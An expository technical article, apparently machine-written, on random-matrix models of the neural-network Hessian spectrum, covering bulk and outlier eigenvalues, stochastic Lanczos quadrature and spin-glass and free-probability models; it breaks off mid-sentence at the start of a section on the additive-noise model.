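# Random-matrix models of the neural-network Hessian and the view that its bulk is noise

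## What is the Hessian of a neural network, and what does its spectrum look like?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss with respect to its weights. It describes the curvature of the loss at the current weights. In measurements across many architectures and datasets, almost all of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie close to zero in a continuous mass, called the bulk, and a few, called outliers, lie far from it.

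Random-matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, offers an explanation of the bulk. Every measured Hessian comes from a finite sample of data, so it contains sampling error, and a large matrix of errors has a spread-out spectrum. In the strongest version of this view, the bulk is noise and only the outliers carry information about the task. Whether this is correct affects practical questions, such as how large the learning rate (the step size of training) can be and how much weight an optimiser should give to a small measured curvature.

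### Curvature in two dimensions and in many

A network with P weights, collected in a vector w, turns an input into an output. A loss function ℓ scores that output against the right answer, and the average of ℓ over examples is the loss L(w) that training lowers. For a small step d away from w,

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ. The matrix is symmetric, so it has P real eigenvalues and P perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its eigenvector: a step of length t in that direction changes the loss by ½λt² on top of what the slope contributes.

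A network with two weights gives a simple example. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and it is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1, with loss L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on the diagonal and 2w₁w₂ − 1 off the diagonal. At the trained point w₁ = w₂ = 1, all four entries equal 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 2 corresponds to increasing both weights equally. Increasing one weight while decreasing the other by the same amount leaves the product unchanged to first order, and this direction has eigenvalue 0. At the untrained point w₁ = w₂ = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the loss curves downward in the direction with the negative eigenvalue.

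For large P it is easier to work with the spectral density, which *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (Chen, 2024) defines by placing a mass of 1/P at each eigenvalue. The spectral density of the trained two-weight network has half of its mass at 0 and half at 2. With millions of weights, the point masses are so close together that the density looks like a smooth curve. The bulk is the part of that curve that holds nearly all of the mass.

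### Batch, empirical and true Hessian

The loss is an average over examples, and so is its Hessian. Three different averages go by the same name in the literature:

- The true Hessian is the expected Hessian of ℓ under the distribution that generates the data.
- The empirical Hessian averages over the N examples of the training set.
- The batch Hessian averages over B sampled examples.

The fluctuation matrix is the difference between a Hessian measured on a sample and the Hessian it estimates. The Hessian of a batch drawn from the training set is naturally compared with the empirical Hessian, and the Hessian of fresh data with the true Hessian.

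At fixed weights, the sampled loss approaches the expected loss as the sample size N grows and the number of weights P stays fixed, by the law of large numbers. But *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) points out that in deep learning P is comparable to N or much larger, and that the two losses may then behave very differently. The error in any single entry of the Hessian shrinks as 1/√N, but errors in many entries can add up in an eigenvalue. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix is about 2σ√P. With 100 million weights, that is 20,000 times the typical error in one entry, so the spectrum of a sampled Hessian can be badly wrong even when every entry is nearly right. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) reports experiments in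 which the overall width of batch-Hessian spectra falls as the batch grows, which matches at least the direction of this effect.

The averaging argument assumes that the weights do not depend on the sample, but training chooses the weights to fit these N examples. The gap between the empirical and the true Hessian of a trained network can therefore have a systematic part as well as a random one.

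### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual matrix

The Hessian also splits in a way that has nothing to do with sampling. Suppose the network has C outputs (one per class, in classification), and let J be the C × P matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights. By the chain rule the gradient of ℓ for one example is Jᵀr, where r holds the derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs. Differentiating Jᵀr once more produces two terms, because both r and J depend on the weights:

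∇²ℓ = JᵀAJ + Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c.

Here A is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the outputs, and ∇²f_c is the matrix of second derivatives of output c with respect to the weights. Averaged over examples, the first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix and the second is the residual matrix. The usual losses are convex in the outputs, so A and the Gauss-Newton matrix are positive semi-definite. Any negative eigenvalue of the Hessian must therefore come from the residual matrix.

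In the two-weight network, J is the row (w₂, w₁), A is 1 and r is w₁w₂ − 1. At the trained point r is 0, so the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. At the origin J is 0, so the whole Hessian, including its eigenvalue of −1, comes from the residual term.

For each example, JᵀAJ has rank at most C, and a sum of N such matrices has rank at most NC, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has at least P − NC zero eigenvalues. Sagun and colleagues give the version for a single output, with at least P − N zeros. Softmax, which turns outputs into class probabilities, gives the same result when a constant is added to every output, so with softmax the rank is at most N(C − 1). A network with 55,660 weights and 1,000 training images in ten classes therefore has a Gauss-Newton matrix of rank at most 9,000, and no Gauss-Newton curvature in at least 46,660 directions. The bound is of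 little use for language models, where every predicted token counts as an example and every vocabulary item as a class, so NC soon exceeds P.

A flat Gauss-Newton matrix implies a flat Hessian only if the second term, the residual, is small. This term vanishes when the network fits every example so well that r is always zero. Otherwise, Sagun and colleagues argue, it averages out if r and the second derivatives of the outputs are uncorrelated across examples. They assume this lack of correlation and do not test it directly, though the small negative eigenvalues they later found are consistent with it.

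### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

The first exact measurements were made on networks small enough for a computer to hold the whole matrix. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, using full-batch gradient descent, and then computed every eigenvalue. Most were at or near zero, and adding hidden units concentrated them there further. In a smaller test, with two clusters of points in the plane and networks of 18 to 434 weights, two eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest at every network size. Those two grew when the clusters overlapped so much that the network could no longer tell them apart. A few small negative eigenvalues remained even when the gradient had shrunk to about 10⁻⁴, so training had stopped at a point that was not strictly a minimum.

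From these results, Sagun and colleagues conjectured that the bulk scales with the size of the network and that the data determine the outliers. The 2017 paper supplied further evidence for both conjectures. To test the first, they trained four networks with 7,960 to 55,660 weights on the same 1,000 digits. At every size, the upper end of the spectrum had the same shape and negative eigenvalues made up the same share of the spectrum. The negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers. To test the second, they drew data from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, one class each, and counted the large Hessian eigenvalues of networks with 4,000 to 5,500 weights.

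The number of outliers matched the number of classes in their main plot, and this became the best-known finding of this work. The match is less consistent in their full table. For networks with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs and zero out negative ones) trained by gradient descent, a cutoff chosen by eye gave 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers. A mechanical rule, cutting at the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues, gave 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50 on the same spectra. With tanh units, the gap rule found two or three outliers whether there were 2 classes or 20. "One outlier per class" fairly describes cases where the outliers are well separated from the bulk, but where the separation is weak, the count depends on how the cutoff is chosen.

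*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reported the same pattern in larger networks. Full-size image classifiers on natural images had a bulk and about as many outliers as classes. The paper traced the outliers to the Gauss-Newton matrix and most of the energy in the bulk to the residual. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explained the outliers by a structure in the derivatives of the network's outputs. Classes in the data need not be the only cause of such a split. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) proves that during gradient descent, the Hessian eigenvalues of a deep linear network (a stack of weight matrices without nonlinearities) separate into a dominant group of r², a bulk of (d₀ + d_L − 2r)r smaller ones, and zeros. Here d₀ and d_L are the input and output dimensions, and r is the number of directions in the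 weight matrices that training changes. With 20 inputs, 10 outputs and r = 5, there are 25 dominant eigenvalues and 100 in the bulk.

### Two laws for large random matrices

To judge whether a bulk looks like noise, one needs to know what noise looks like. For symmetric matrices the basic answer is the semicircle law. Fill a symmetric P × P matrix with independent entries of mean zero and variance s²/P, apart from the symmetry. As P grows, its spectral density approaches

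ρ(λ) = √(4s² − λ²) / (2πs²) for λ between −2s and 2s,

and zero elsewhere. The curve is half an ellipse, symmetric about zero, with sharp edges at ±2s. The number s is the noise scale, half the radius.

The Marchenko-Pastur law covers sample covariance matrices. Draw N vectors with P independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², average their outer products, and write q = P/N. The density approaches

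ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²qλ) between the edges λ± = σ²(1 ± √q)²,

with an additional point mass of 1 − 1/q at zero when q exceeds 1. Suppose there are four times as many weights as examples. The population covariance has every eigenvalue equal to σ². The sample covariance has three quarters of its eigenvalues at zero and spreads the remaining quarter from σ² to 9σ². None of that spread reflects any structure in the data.

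A random matrix can have a predictable spectrum because averages over the spectrum are averages over an enormous number of entries. The mean of λ² over all the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix above equals the sum of its P² squared entries divided by P. Its expected value is s², and its typical relative deviation is of order 1/P, or one part in a million for a million weights. The mean of λ⁴ is a sum over products of four entries that form a closed loop, from index i to j to k to l and back to i. A product that contains any entry only once averages to zero. In the limit, only the loops with i = k and those with j = l contribute, and each family adds s⁴, for a total of 2s⁴. The same method gives 5s⁶, 14s⁸ and so on for the higher even moments, and the semicircle is the only distribution with this sequence. Under mild conditions, the limiting spectrum depends on the distribution of the entries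 only through its variance.

The Gauss-Newton matrix has the form of a sample covariance matrix, with suitably scaled output gradients as the vectors, so the second law, Marchenko-Pastur, is the obvious one to test on it. An earlier version of *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, by Sagun, Evci and colleagues, did this for logistic regression, a one-layer classifier whose residual matrix is exactly zero. With all the data in one Gaussian cluster, the setting reduced to the Marchenko-Pastur case. With two clusters, the law failed. One eigenvalue separated from the rest, with values between 93 and 819 depending on q, and the others shrank towards zero. Even this one-layer model therefore has a bulk and an outlier, and the outlier appears once the data have two classes. Finding out whether the bulk of a real network follows either law requires measuring its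 eigenvalue density, which takes a special method at this scale.

### Measuring a spectrum without storing the matrix

The Hessian of a network with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store, let alone diagonalise. But a computer can quickly multiply the Hessian H by a vector v. Barak Pearlmutter published a method in 1994 that computes the gradient g, forms the number gᵀv, and differentiates it with respect to the weights. Since v is constant, the result is Hv, and the calculation takes about as long as computing a few gradients.

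Stochastic Lanczos quadrature builds a density estimate from such products alone:

1. Draw a random vector of length one with P entries, the probe q₀.
2. Multiply it by H, subtract the component along q₀, and rescale the remainder to length one. This is q₁.
3. Continue from the newest vector: multiply by H, subtract the components along the last two vectors, rescale. Because H is symmetric, the result is automatically perpendicular to all the earlier vectors as well, in exact arithmetic.
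4. After m steps, arrange the subtraction and rescaling coefficients in an m × m matrix T that is zero except on the diagonal and next to it. Compute the eigenvalues of T, known as Ritz values, and the first entry of each of its eigenvectors.

The estimate puts a point mass at each Ritz value, equal to the square of that first entry. Chen shows that for every polynomial p of degree below 2m, the average of p weighted by these m masses equals q₀ᵀp(H)q₀ exactly. That quantity is also an average of p over the true eigenvalues, with each eigenvalue weighted by the squared overlap between its eigenvector and the probe instead of by 1/P. For a random probe the squared overlap is 1/P on average, and over millions of eigenvalues the deviations largely cancel. A single probe could give almost any split of the mass in two dimensions, but one is usually plenty in a billion. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature*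 (2022) notes that the number of probes needed for a given accuracy falls as the matrix grows, as long as that accuracy is not too fine.

The number of steps is the real limit. Theorists state the error as a Wasserstein distance, the area between the cumulative curves of the estimated and the true density. For a spectrum scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, bound the expected error per unit of mass by

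18/(m − 1) + √(π²/(3nP)),

where n is the number of probes. The second term is negligible for any modern network. The first equals 2 at ten steps, and 2 is the largest distance that two such densities can have, so at ten steps the theorem guarantees nothing. Its constants are generous and practice is often better. But the one-over-m rate is no artefact of the proof: *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) exhibits matrices on which the method needs at least 1/(8t) products to bring the error down to a fraction t of the full width of the spectrum. On such matrices ten products cannot reach an error below about an eightieth of the width.

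That width runs from the lowest outlier to the highest. Lanczos iteration finds isolated extreme eigenvalues within a few steps but resolves the closely spaced interior eigenvalues slowly. The shape of the bulk is therefore hard to estimate when a Hessian has distant outliers and a narrow bulk.

Rounding errors add "ghost" copies of eigenvalues. Step 3 relies on the new vector being perpendicular to all the earlier ones but includes no check. As these errors accumulate, the vectors stop being perpendicular just when a Ritz value has converged to an eigenvalue. The iteration then finds the same eigenvalue again. In Chen's example the largest eigenvalues are 1000, 588.17 and 345.97, but the computed list begins 1000, 1000, 1000, 588.17, 588.17. One fix is to explicitly make each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, which requires keeping them all in memory. For a model with 70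 billion weights, one such vector takes 280 gigabytes in single precision.

Ghosts do little harm to the estimated density. Chen collects results showing that the masses in a cluster of ghosts add up to about the mass of the one true eigenvalue, and that the polynomial averages stay accurate to near rounding error. But because of ghosts, counting outlying Ritz values is not a reliable way to count outlier eigenvalues.

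### From small networks to 100 billion parameters

Large language models are too big for one processor, and common training software spreads the weights over many in a way that breaks Pearlmutter's double differentiation. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) instead places whole layers on different processors of a single machine, which keeps the double differentiation intact but leaves most of the processors idle at any moment. One Hessian-vector product for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took three hours on eight GPUs. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without re-orthogonalisation, several ghosts had appeared by step 25, and Granziol used about ten steps for the largest runs to avoid wasting products on repeats. According to Chen, further steps would still have sharpened the density, so the case for stopping there is that it saves computing time.

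For the 70-billion-parameter model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ten steps produced ten Ritz values. Nine lie between −82,222 and 21,408 and together hold less than a billionth of the mass, equivalent to about fifty of the 70 billion directions. The tenth, at 0.0145, holds all the rest, so a single point represents the entire bulk. Such a measurement locates outliers but cannot show whether the bulk follows a semicircle, a Marchenko-Pastur curve or some other shape. As Granziol acknowledges, it also cannot separate exactly flat directions from nearly flat ones. On a second dataset, for example, the large mass was at 10⁻⁶. The large negative outliers differ from what was found in the small networks of 2017, and Granziol calls them strange for a trained model.

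Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoided differentiating twice. They computed the gradient with the weights shifted by a small step ε along v, computed it again with the weights shifted by ε the other way, and divided the difference by 2ε. This needs only ordinary gradients, so it works with standard training software. On a 32-billion-parameter model, a Hessian-vector product took 22 seconds instead of 90, with a larger batch. They also produced a spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model, using ten steps without re-orthogonalisation, and again found large negative eigenvalues.

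This approximation introduces a new source of error, because the step ε must be neither too long nor too short. A long step averages the curvature over a stretch of the loss surface, with an error that grows as ε². A short step requires subtracting two nearly equal gradients, which magnifies their rounding errors as 1/ε. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² they vanished, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. A badly chosen step can therefore produce the noise bulk that the theory predicts.

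The run on the 120-billion-parameter model used a step of ε = 10⁻⁴, which may have been too small. Granziol and Juarev's error bound accounts for rounding in the gradients but not in the shifted weights. A unit vector with 120 billion entries has a typical entry of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the step moves a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. If the software follows the published algorithm as written and adds the step to single-precision weights, rounding erases many of the shifts, and coarser number formats would lose more. By the same arithmetic, a step of 10⁻⁵ is too small for Pythia-160M and 10⁻⁴ is large enough, which is consistent with its outliers disappearing at 10⁻⁵ and returning at 10⁻⁴.

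## Can the Hessian be modelled as random because weights and data are random?

The first random-matrix models of the Hessian treated the network itself as random and ignored sampling error. If the inputs, the weights or both are independent random numbers, a Hessian built from many of them should have the spectrum of a large random matrix. When this holds, the theory also predicts how many directions lead downhill at a given loss, and therefore where training can get stuck.

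### The loss as a spin glass

A spin glass is a model of a disordered magnet, in which many variables interact through random couplings that never change. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, derived one from a ReLU network with a single output. The output of such a network is a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input to the output and contributes the value of that input times the product of the weights along the way, provided that every unit on the path is active. With D layers of weights, each term contains D weights. Five assumptions complete the derivation:

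- Every path has its own input value, an independent standard Gaussian number.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- The network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ to the power D is the number of paths.
- Every ordered product of D distinct weights occurs equally often among the paths.
- The mean squared weight is constant, so the weights lie on a sphere.

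A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 20,100 weights and a million paths, and each input feeds 10,000 of those paths. The model replaces it with 100 distinct weights and a million independent Gaussian numbers. For the absolute loss, and for the hinge loss with one further independence assumption, the training loss then becomes, up to constants,

L(w) = Λ^(−(D−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_D} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_D},

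where the sum runs over all combinations of D indices. This is the energy of the D-spin spherical spin glass.

Apart from a shift, the Hessian of this function belongs to the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), the symmetric matrices with independent Gaussian entries. Its entries are sums of the Gaussian coefficients X, so they are Gaussian. All points on the sphere are statistically equivalent, so we can look at the point where only one weight is nonzero. There, the entry in row i and column j depends only on coefficients with indices i, j and D − 2 copies of that weight's index. Different entries use different coefficients, so they are independent. The gradient uses other coefficients, so requiring it to be zero doesn't change the distribution of these entries.

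The shift comes from the sphere. Because the weights must follow a curved surface, every eigenvalue changes by −Du, where u = L/Λ is the loss per distinct weight. The spectrum is a semicircle with radius 2√(D(D−1)) and centre −Du. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) gives the same result in other units. As the loss falls, the semicircle slides to the right, and it clears zero at

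u = −2√((D−1)/D).

Choromanska and colleagues call this level the energy barrier. Above it, a fixed share of the semicircle lies below zero, so every critical point (a point with zero gradient) is a saddle with many directions of descent, while below it minima far outnumber saddles. For D = 3, the barrier is at −1.633 and the global minimum is at about −1.657. All the minima are therefore within 1.5% of the best one, which would explain why large networks reach similar losses from different starting points.

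Saddles can still occur below the barrier if a few eigenvalues stray out of the semicircle. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had counted them for spin glasses in *Random Matrices and Complexity of Spin Glasses* (2010). Below level u, the expected number of critical points with exactly k negative eigenvalues is roughly

exp(Λ[½ log(D−1) − (D−2)u²/(4(D−1)) − (k+1)I(u)]),

where I(u) is positive below the barrier. Each additional negative eigenvalue costs another factor of exp(−ΛI(u)), so saddles with more negative eigenvalues die out at a higher loss. The lowest band of losses contains only minima, the next contains minima and saddles with one negative eigenvalue, and so on up to the barrier. This is the layering claim.

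To test the theory, Choromanska and colleagues trained networks with 25 to 500 hidden units on shrunken MNIST digits, using 1,000 random starts in all, and ran gradient descent on simulated spin glasses. In both cases the final losses clustered more tightly as the system grew. About 1% of the Hessian eigenvalues at the networks' solutions were negative, after eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude were set to zero. This is weak evidence for the GOE, since other theories could also explain similar final losses, and we can infer little about the spectrum's shape from a count of negative eigenvalues. The shape is a problem for the model because nearly all the eigenvalues in measured networks are close to zero. The model's semicircle at the lowest minimum for D = 3 runs from 0.07 to 9.87, with less than 0.2% of its eigenvalues in the lowest hundredth of that range.

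### Objections to the glass picture

Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, asked how much of the layering claim still holds if the Hessian is only approximately GOE. The proof requires the probability that the low eigenvalues stray from the edge of the semicircle to be of order exp(−CP²), for some constant C. That bound relies on the distribution of a GOE matrix being unchanged by rotation, a symmetry that is lost if the entries have unequal variances or are not Gaussian. The bulk may still approach a semicircle, but the general theorem that Granziol cites only gives an error shrinking as P^(−1/4). The weaker bound matters because the number of critical points is exponential in Λ, so even an event with a one-in-a-billion chance at each point will occur at a great many of them.

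This part of the argument means that the proof of layering no longer applies, but it doesn't show that layering is false. Unequal variances are realistic, though. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived random-matrix limits for separate blocks of the Hessian at random initial weights. They found that the diagonal blocks increasingly dominate as the number of classes grows.

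Outliers are a more serious problem for the theory. If the structure of the data gives the Hessian three negative outliers, a saddle with three downhill directions needs no rare fluctuation and can appear in a band where the theory predicts only minima. Granziol found negative eigenvalues separated from the bulk in trained image classifiers. He also argues that outliers invalidate the energy barrier, which seems too strong for a fixed number of outliers. Adding a matrix of rank r moves each eigenvalue past at most r of its neighbours, so if a fixed share of a large semicircle lies below zero, nearly the same share remains there after the outliers are added. A fixed number of outliers would therefore eliminate the layers but not the barrier.

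Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, tested the analogy by tracking training over time. A 3-spin glass that descends from a random start gets stuck among its highest and widest minima, and going lower would take a time exponential in its size. The image classifiers they trained reached a loss of almost zero, the lowest possible value. They also measured how far the weights move in a given time. The spins in a glass move more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing, but the networks stopped ageing once their loss was near zero. Their weights then diffused at a rate set by the noise in the gradients, though the deepest network, an 18-layer ResNet, did not train long enough to fully reach this regime.

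When they cut one network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, its loss stalled above zero and its movement did resemble that of a glass. They conjectured that networks with too few weights are in a glassy phase and networks with plenty are in an easy one. If so, the spin glass describes networks with too few weights, which people avoid using.

Relaxing individual assumptions has not justified the link between neural networks and spin glasses. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) removed the restriction to ReLU units in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the approach. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, more recent work uses spin glasses as convenient landscapes for studying gradient descent and no longer tries to derive them from networks.

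### A Wishart matrix plus a Wigner matrix

*Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri, 2017) keeps more of the Hessian's structure by modelling the Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual matrix separately, for a squared loss. If the derivatives of the outputs are independent Gaussians, the Gauss-Newton matrix is a Wishart matrix, meaning a sample covariance matrix of Gaussian vectors. Its spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with q = P/N, scaled so that σ = 1. The paper assumes that the residual matrix is a Wigner matrix (symmetric, with independent entries), which has a semicircle spectrum. The entries are proportional to the prediction errors, so their noise scale s grows with the loss as s² = 2ε, where ε is half the mean squared error.

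The spectrum of the sum of two matrices depends on how their eigenvectors line up as well as on their individual spectra. Suppose two large matrices each have half their eigenvalues at 1 and half at −1. If they share their eigenvectors, the sum has eigenvalues 2 and −2 when their eigenvalues match, and is zero when their eigenvalues are opposite. If a random rotation separates the two sets of eigenvectors, the eigenvalues of the sum have a smooth density 1/(π√(4 − λ²)) between −2 and 2. Free addition gives the spectrum in this last case, and Pennington and Bahri assumed that it applies to the two parts of the Hessian.

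The calculation uses two transforms:

1. The Stieltjes transform G(z) is the average of 1/(z − λ) over the spectrum. The density at λ is −1/π times the imaginary part of G just above the real axis at λ.
2. The R transform comes from inverting G, so that z becomes a function of G, and subtracting 1/G: R(G) = z(G) − 1/G.

Under free addition the R transforms add, much as the logarithms of characteristic functions add for independent random numbers. The semicircle has R = s²G, and the Marchenko-Pastur law with σ = 1 has R = 1/(1 − qG). Their sum gives

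z = 1/G + 1/(1 − qG) + 2εG,

or, after multiplying out,

2εqG³ − (2ε + qz)G² + (z + q − 1)G − 1 = 0.

We can plot the spectrum by solving this cubic at each real z. The Hessian has eigenvalues wherever two of the roots are complex, and the imaginary part of those roots gives the density.

For q below 1, negative eigenvalues appear once the loss exceeds

ε_c = (1 − 20q − 8q² + (1 + 8q)^(3/2)) / 16.

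With far more examples than weights, q is close to 0 and the Gauss-Newton matrix is close to the identity. The Hessian's spectrum is then a semicircle centred on 1, and its lower edge reaches zero at a loss of ε = 1/8. At ε = 1/2, about a fifth of the eigenvalues are negative. With four examples per weight, the lower edge reaches zero at ε = 0.044. At that loss, the residual matrix has eigenvalues down to −0.59 and the smallest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue is 0.25, but the sum of the two matrices has no negative eigenvalues. This is because the most negative direction of the residual matrix is a mixture of many Gauss-Newton directions, most of which have far more curvature than the minimum.

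At q = 1 the threshold falls to zero. When there are more weights than examples (q > 1), some eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are exactly zero, and any nonzero residual spreads them to both sides of zero. At q = 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero, so about three eighths become negative as soon as the loss is positive. The model therefore has no minima above zero loss when q > 1, so it fits the easy phase described by Baity-Jesi and colleagues better than the spin glass does.

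Just above the threshold, the predicted fraction of negative eigenvalues grows as (ε − ε_c)^(3/2). Pennington and Bahri searched for critical points of small one-hidden-layer networks on a memorisation task, and found that the fraction did grow with this power when it was small. However, any density that ends in a square-root edge has a mass proportional to δ^(3/2) below zero when the edge moves a distance δ past zero. The exponent therefore supports the shape of the edge, but not the particular matrices or the free addition. In the simulations, the loss at the minima was also close to ½(1 − q)², which the model did not explain and Pennington and Bahri left as an open problem. Granziol later found that neither part of the Hessian had its assumed density in a trained image classifier.

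### Exact spectra for one-layer models

Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, gave up depth in exchange for exact results. Their models are generalised linear models, in which both the label and the prediction depend on the input x only through a weighted sum of its entries. Logistic regression is the standard example. The label depends on w*ᵀx for some true weights w*, and the loss compares it with wᵀx. The Hessian is

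H = (1/N) Σ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to wᵀxᵢ. This is a sample covariance matrix in which each example has its own weight. In logistic regression the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. An example at p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.99.

For Gaussian inputs with identity covariance, their limiting equation for the bulk, written with the transforms above, is

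z = 1/G + E[g/(1 − qgG)],

where E averages over examples. If g is constant, this is the Marchenko-Pastur law. Otherwise the law fails, sometimes slightly and sometimes badly. In their simulations with 800 weights and 6,000 examples, the logistic loss gave a spectrum that looked like a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur curve, because g can never exceed 1/4 and varied little. Changing the loss to exp(−y wᵀx) on the same kind of data produced a long tail, and in the limit the spectrum has no upper edge at all. The inputs matter as well. When half of the input directions had variance 1 and half had variance 4, the bulk split in two, whereas with variances 1 and 2 it stayed in one piece.

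Outliers come from two sources in this theory. A non-zero mean of the inputs can produce one, which fits the outlier that Sagun and colleagues saw in logistic regression on data with two clusters. The directions w and w* can produce others even when the inputs have mean zero, and these can lie below the bulk as well as above it. In phase retrieval, where the label is the square of w*ᵀx, the eigenvector of the top outlier pointed partly along w*, so it carried information about the weights that define the labels. But with the squared loss, the bulk of that model has no upper edge. The outlier disappears into the bulk as the problem grows, so an outlier seen at one size may not persist at larger ones.

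These theorems hold for a w chosen independently of the sample, so they do not cover weights fitted to the same examples. They do show that the bulk has no universal shape, even with one layer and Gaussian inputs. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) has since derived the Hessian eigenvalues as a function of the dataset for deep linear networks of any width and depth.

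### Random weights and random samples

In Liao and Mahoney's model, the weights are fixed and the spread of the bulk comes from the finite sample. With constant g, identity covariance and zero mean, all of the spread is sampling error, as in the Marchenko-Pastur example in the previous section, and more data would shrink the bulk towards a single point.

The same Marchenko-Pastur law can arise with unlimited data. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) drew the weights of a "teacher" network at random and gave a "student" network the same weights. They averaged the loss over the Gaussian input distribution, so there was no sampling error. For a linear network with one hidden layer, each non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is the squared length of the output weights plus an eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ holds the first-layer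 weights. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, the Hessian has 10,000 eigenvalues of exactly zero and 100 others, spread between about 1 and 5 along a shifted Marchenko-Pastur curve. Because this curve comes entirely from the random weights, finding one like it in a measured Hessian is not enough to show that the bulk is sampling noise.

Random weights can also produce a bulk near zero. Yossi Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, studied the expected loss of wide ReLU networks at random initial weights. Averaged over those weights, the Hessian has one small positive eigenvalue whose multiplicity grows as the square of the width. For a single random draw, the share of eigenvalues near zero tends to one as the network widens. Arjevani attributes this to symmetry. He objects that random-matrix models work in the limit of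 large size, but the same pattern of bulk and outliers already appears in very small networks.

Trained weights are no longer independent random numbers, which complicates this approach. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) followed the singular values of the weight matrices during training. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the random bulk from initialisation stayed in place and a few outliers emerged from it. In ImageNet classifiers and language models, which have many more outputs, training reshaped the whole bulk. A Hessian model with independent random weights is therefore least plausible for the networks of most interest today. One alternative is to draw the weights with a probability that depends on their training loss. *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*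 (2026) computes the Hessian spectrum at typical weights drawn this way for a small solvable network.

The additive-noise model holds the weights fixed and treats only the choice of examples as random, so it needs no assumption about how the weights were trained. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) develops a general version, which adds to the true Hessian a noise matrix whose bulk need not follow any standard law.

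Randomness in the weights and randomness in the data affect an optimiser differently. A bulk that comes from random weights is real curvature, and a small step along one of its eigenvectors changes the expected loss as the eigenvalue predicts. Curvature from sampling error would not reappear in a fresh sample. The two-weight network of the previous section has both kinds of randomness if its inputs are standard Gaussian and each target equals its input. Its non-zero true curvature is 2 at the solution w₁ = w₂ = 1 and 4.25 at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½, which fits the data equally well. Estimating either curvature from a batch of 200 examples gives a typical error of 10%. A larger batch reduces that error but not the difference between 2 and 4.25.

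## What spectrum does a sum of many per-example fluctuations have?

Let hᵢ be the Hessian of the loss on example i, H_N the empirical Hessian and H_B the batch Hessian, all at the same fixed weights. The additive-noise model is

H_B = H_N + X,

where X is the fluctuation matrix. Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, used it to work out how the largest curvatures in a batch depend on the batch size, and a journal version with Stefan Zohren and Stephen Roberts followed in 2022.

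The equation always holds because X is defined as the difference between the two matrices. The model's substantive claims are that the spectrum of X is a semicircle, and that H_N has low rank, meaning few non-zero eigenvalues, so that almost everything in the bulk of a batch Hessian is noise. Both claims are hard to defend for networks and batches of ordinary size.

### The size of the fluctuation

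An example in the batch has weight 1/B in H_B and 1/N in H_N. An example outside the batch has weight 0 in H_B and 1/N in H_N. Therefore

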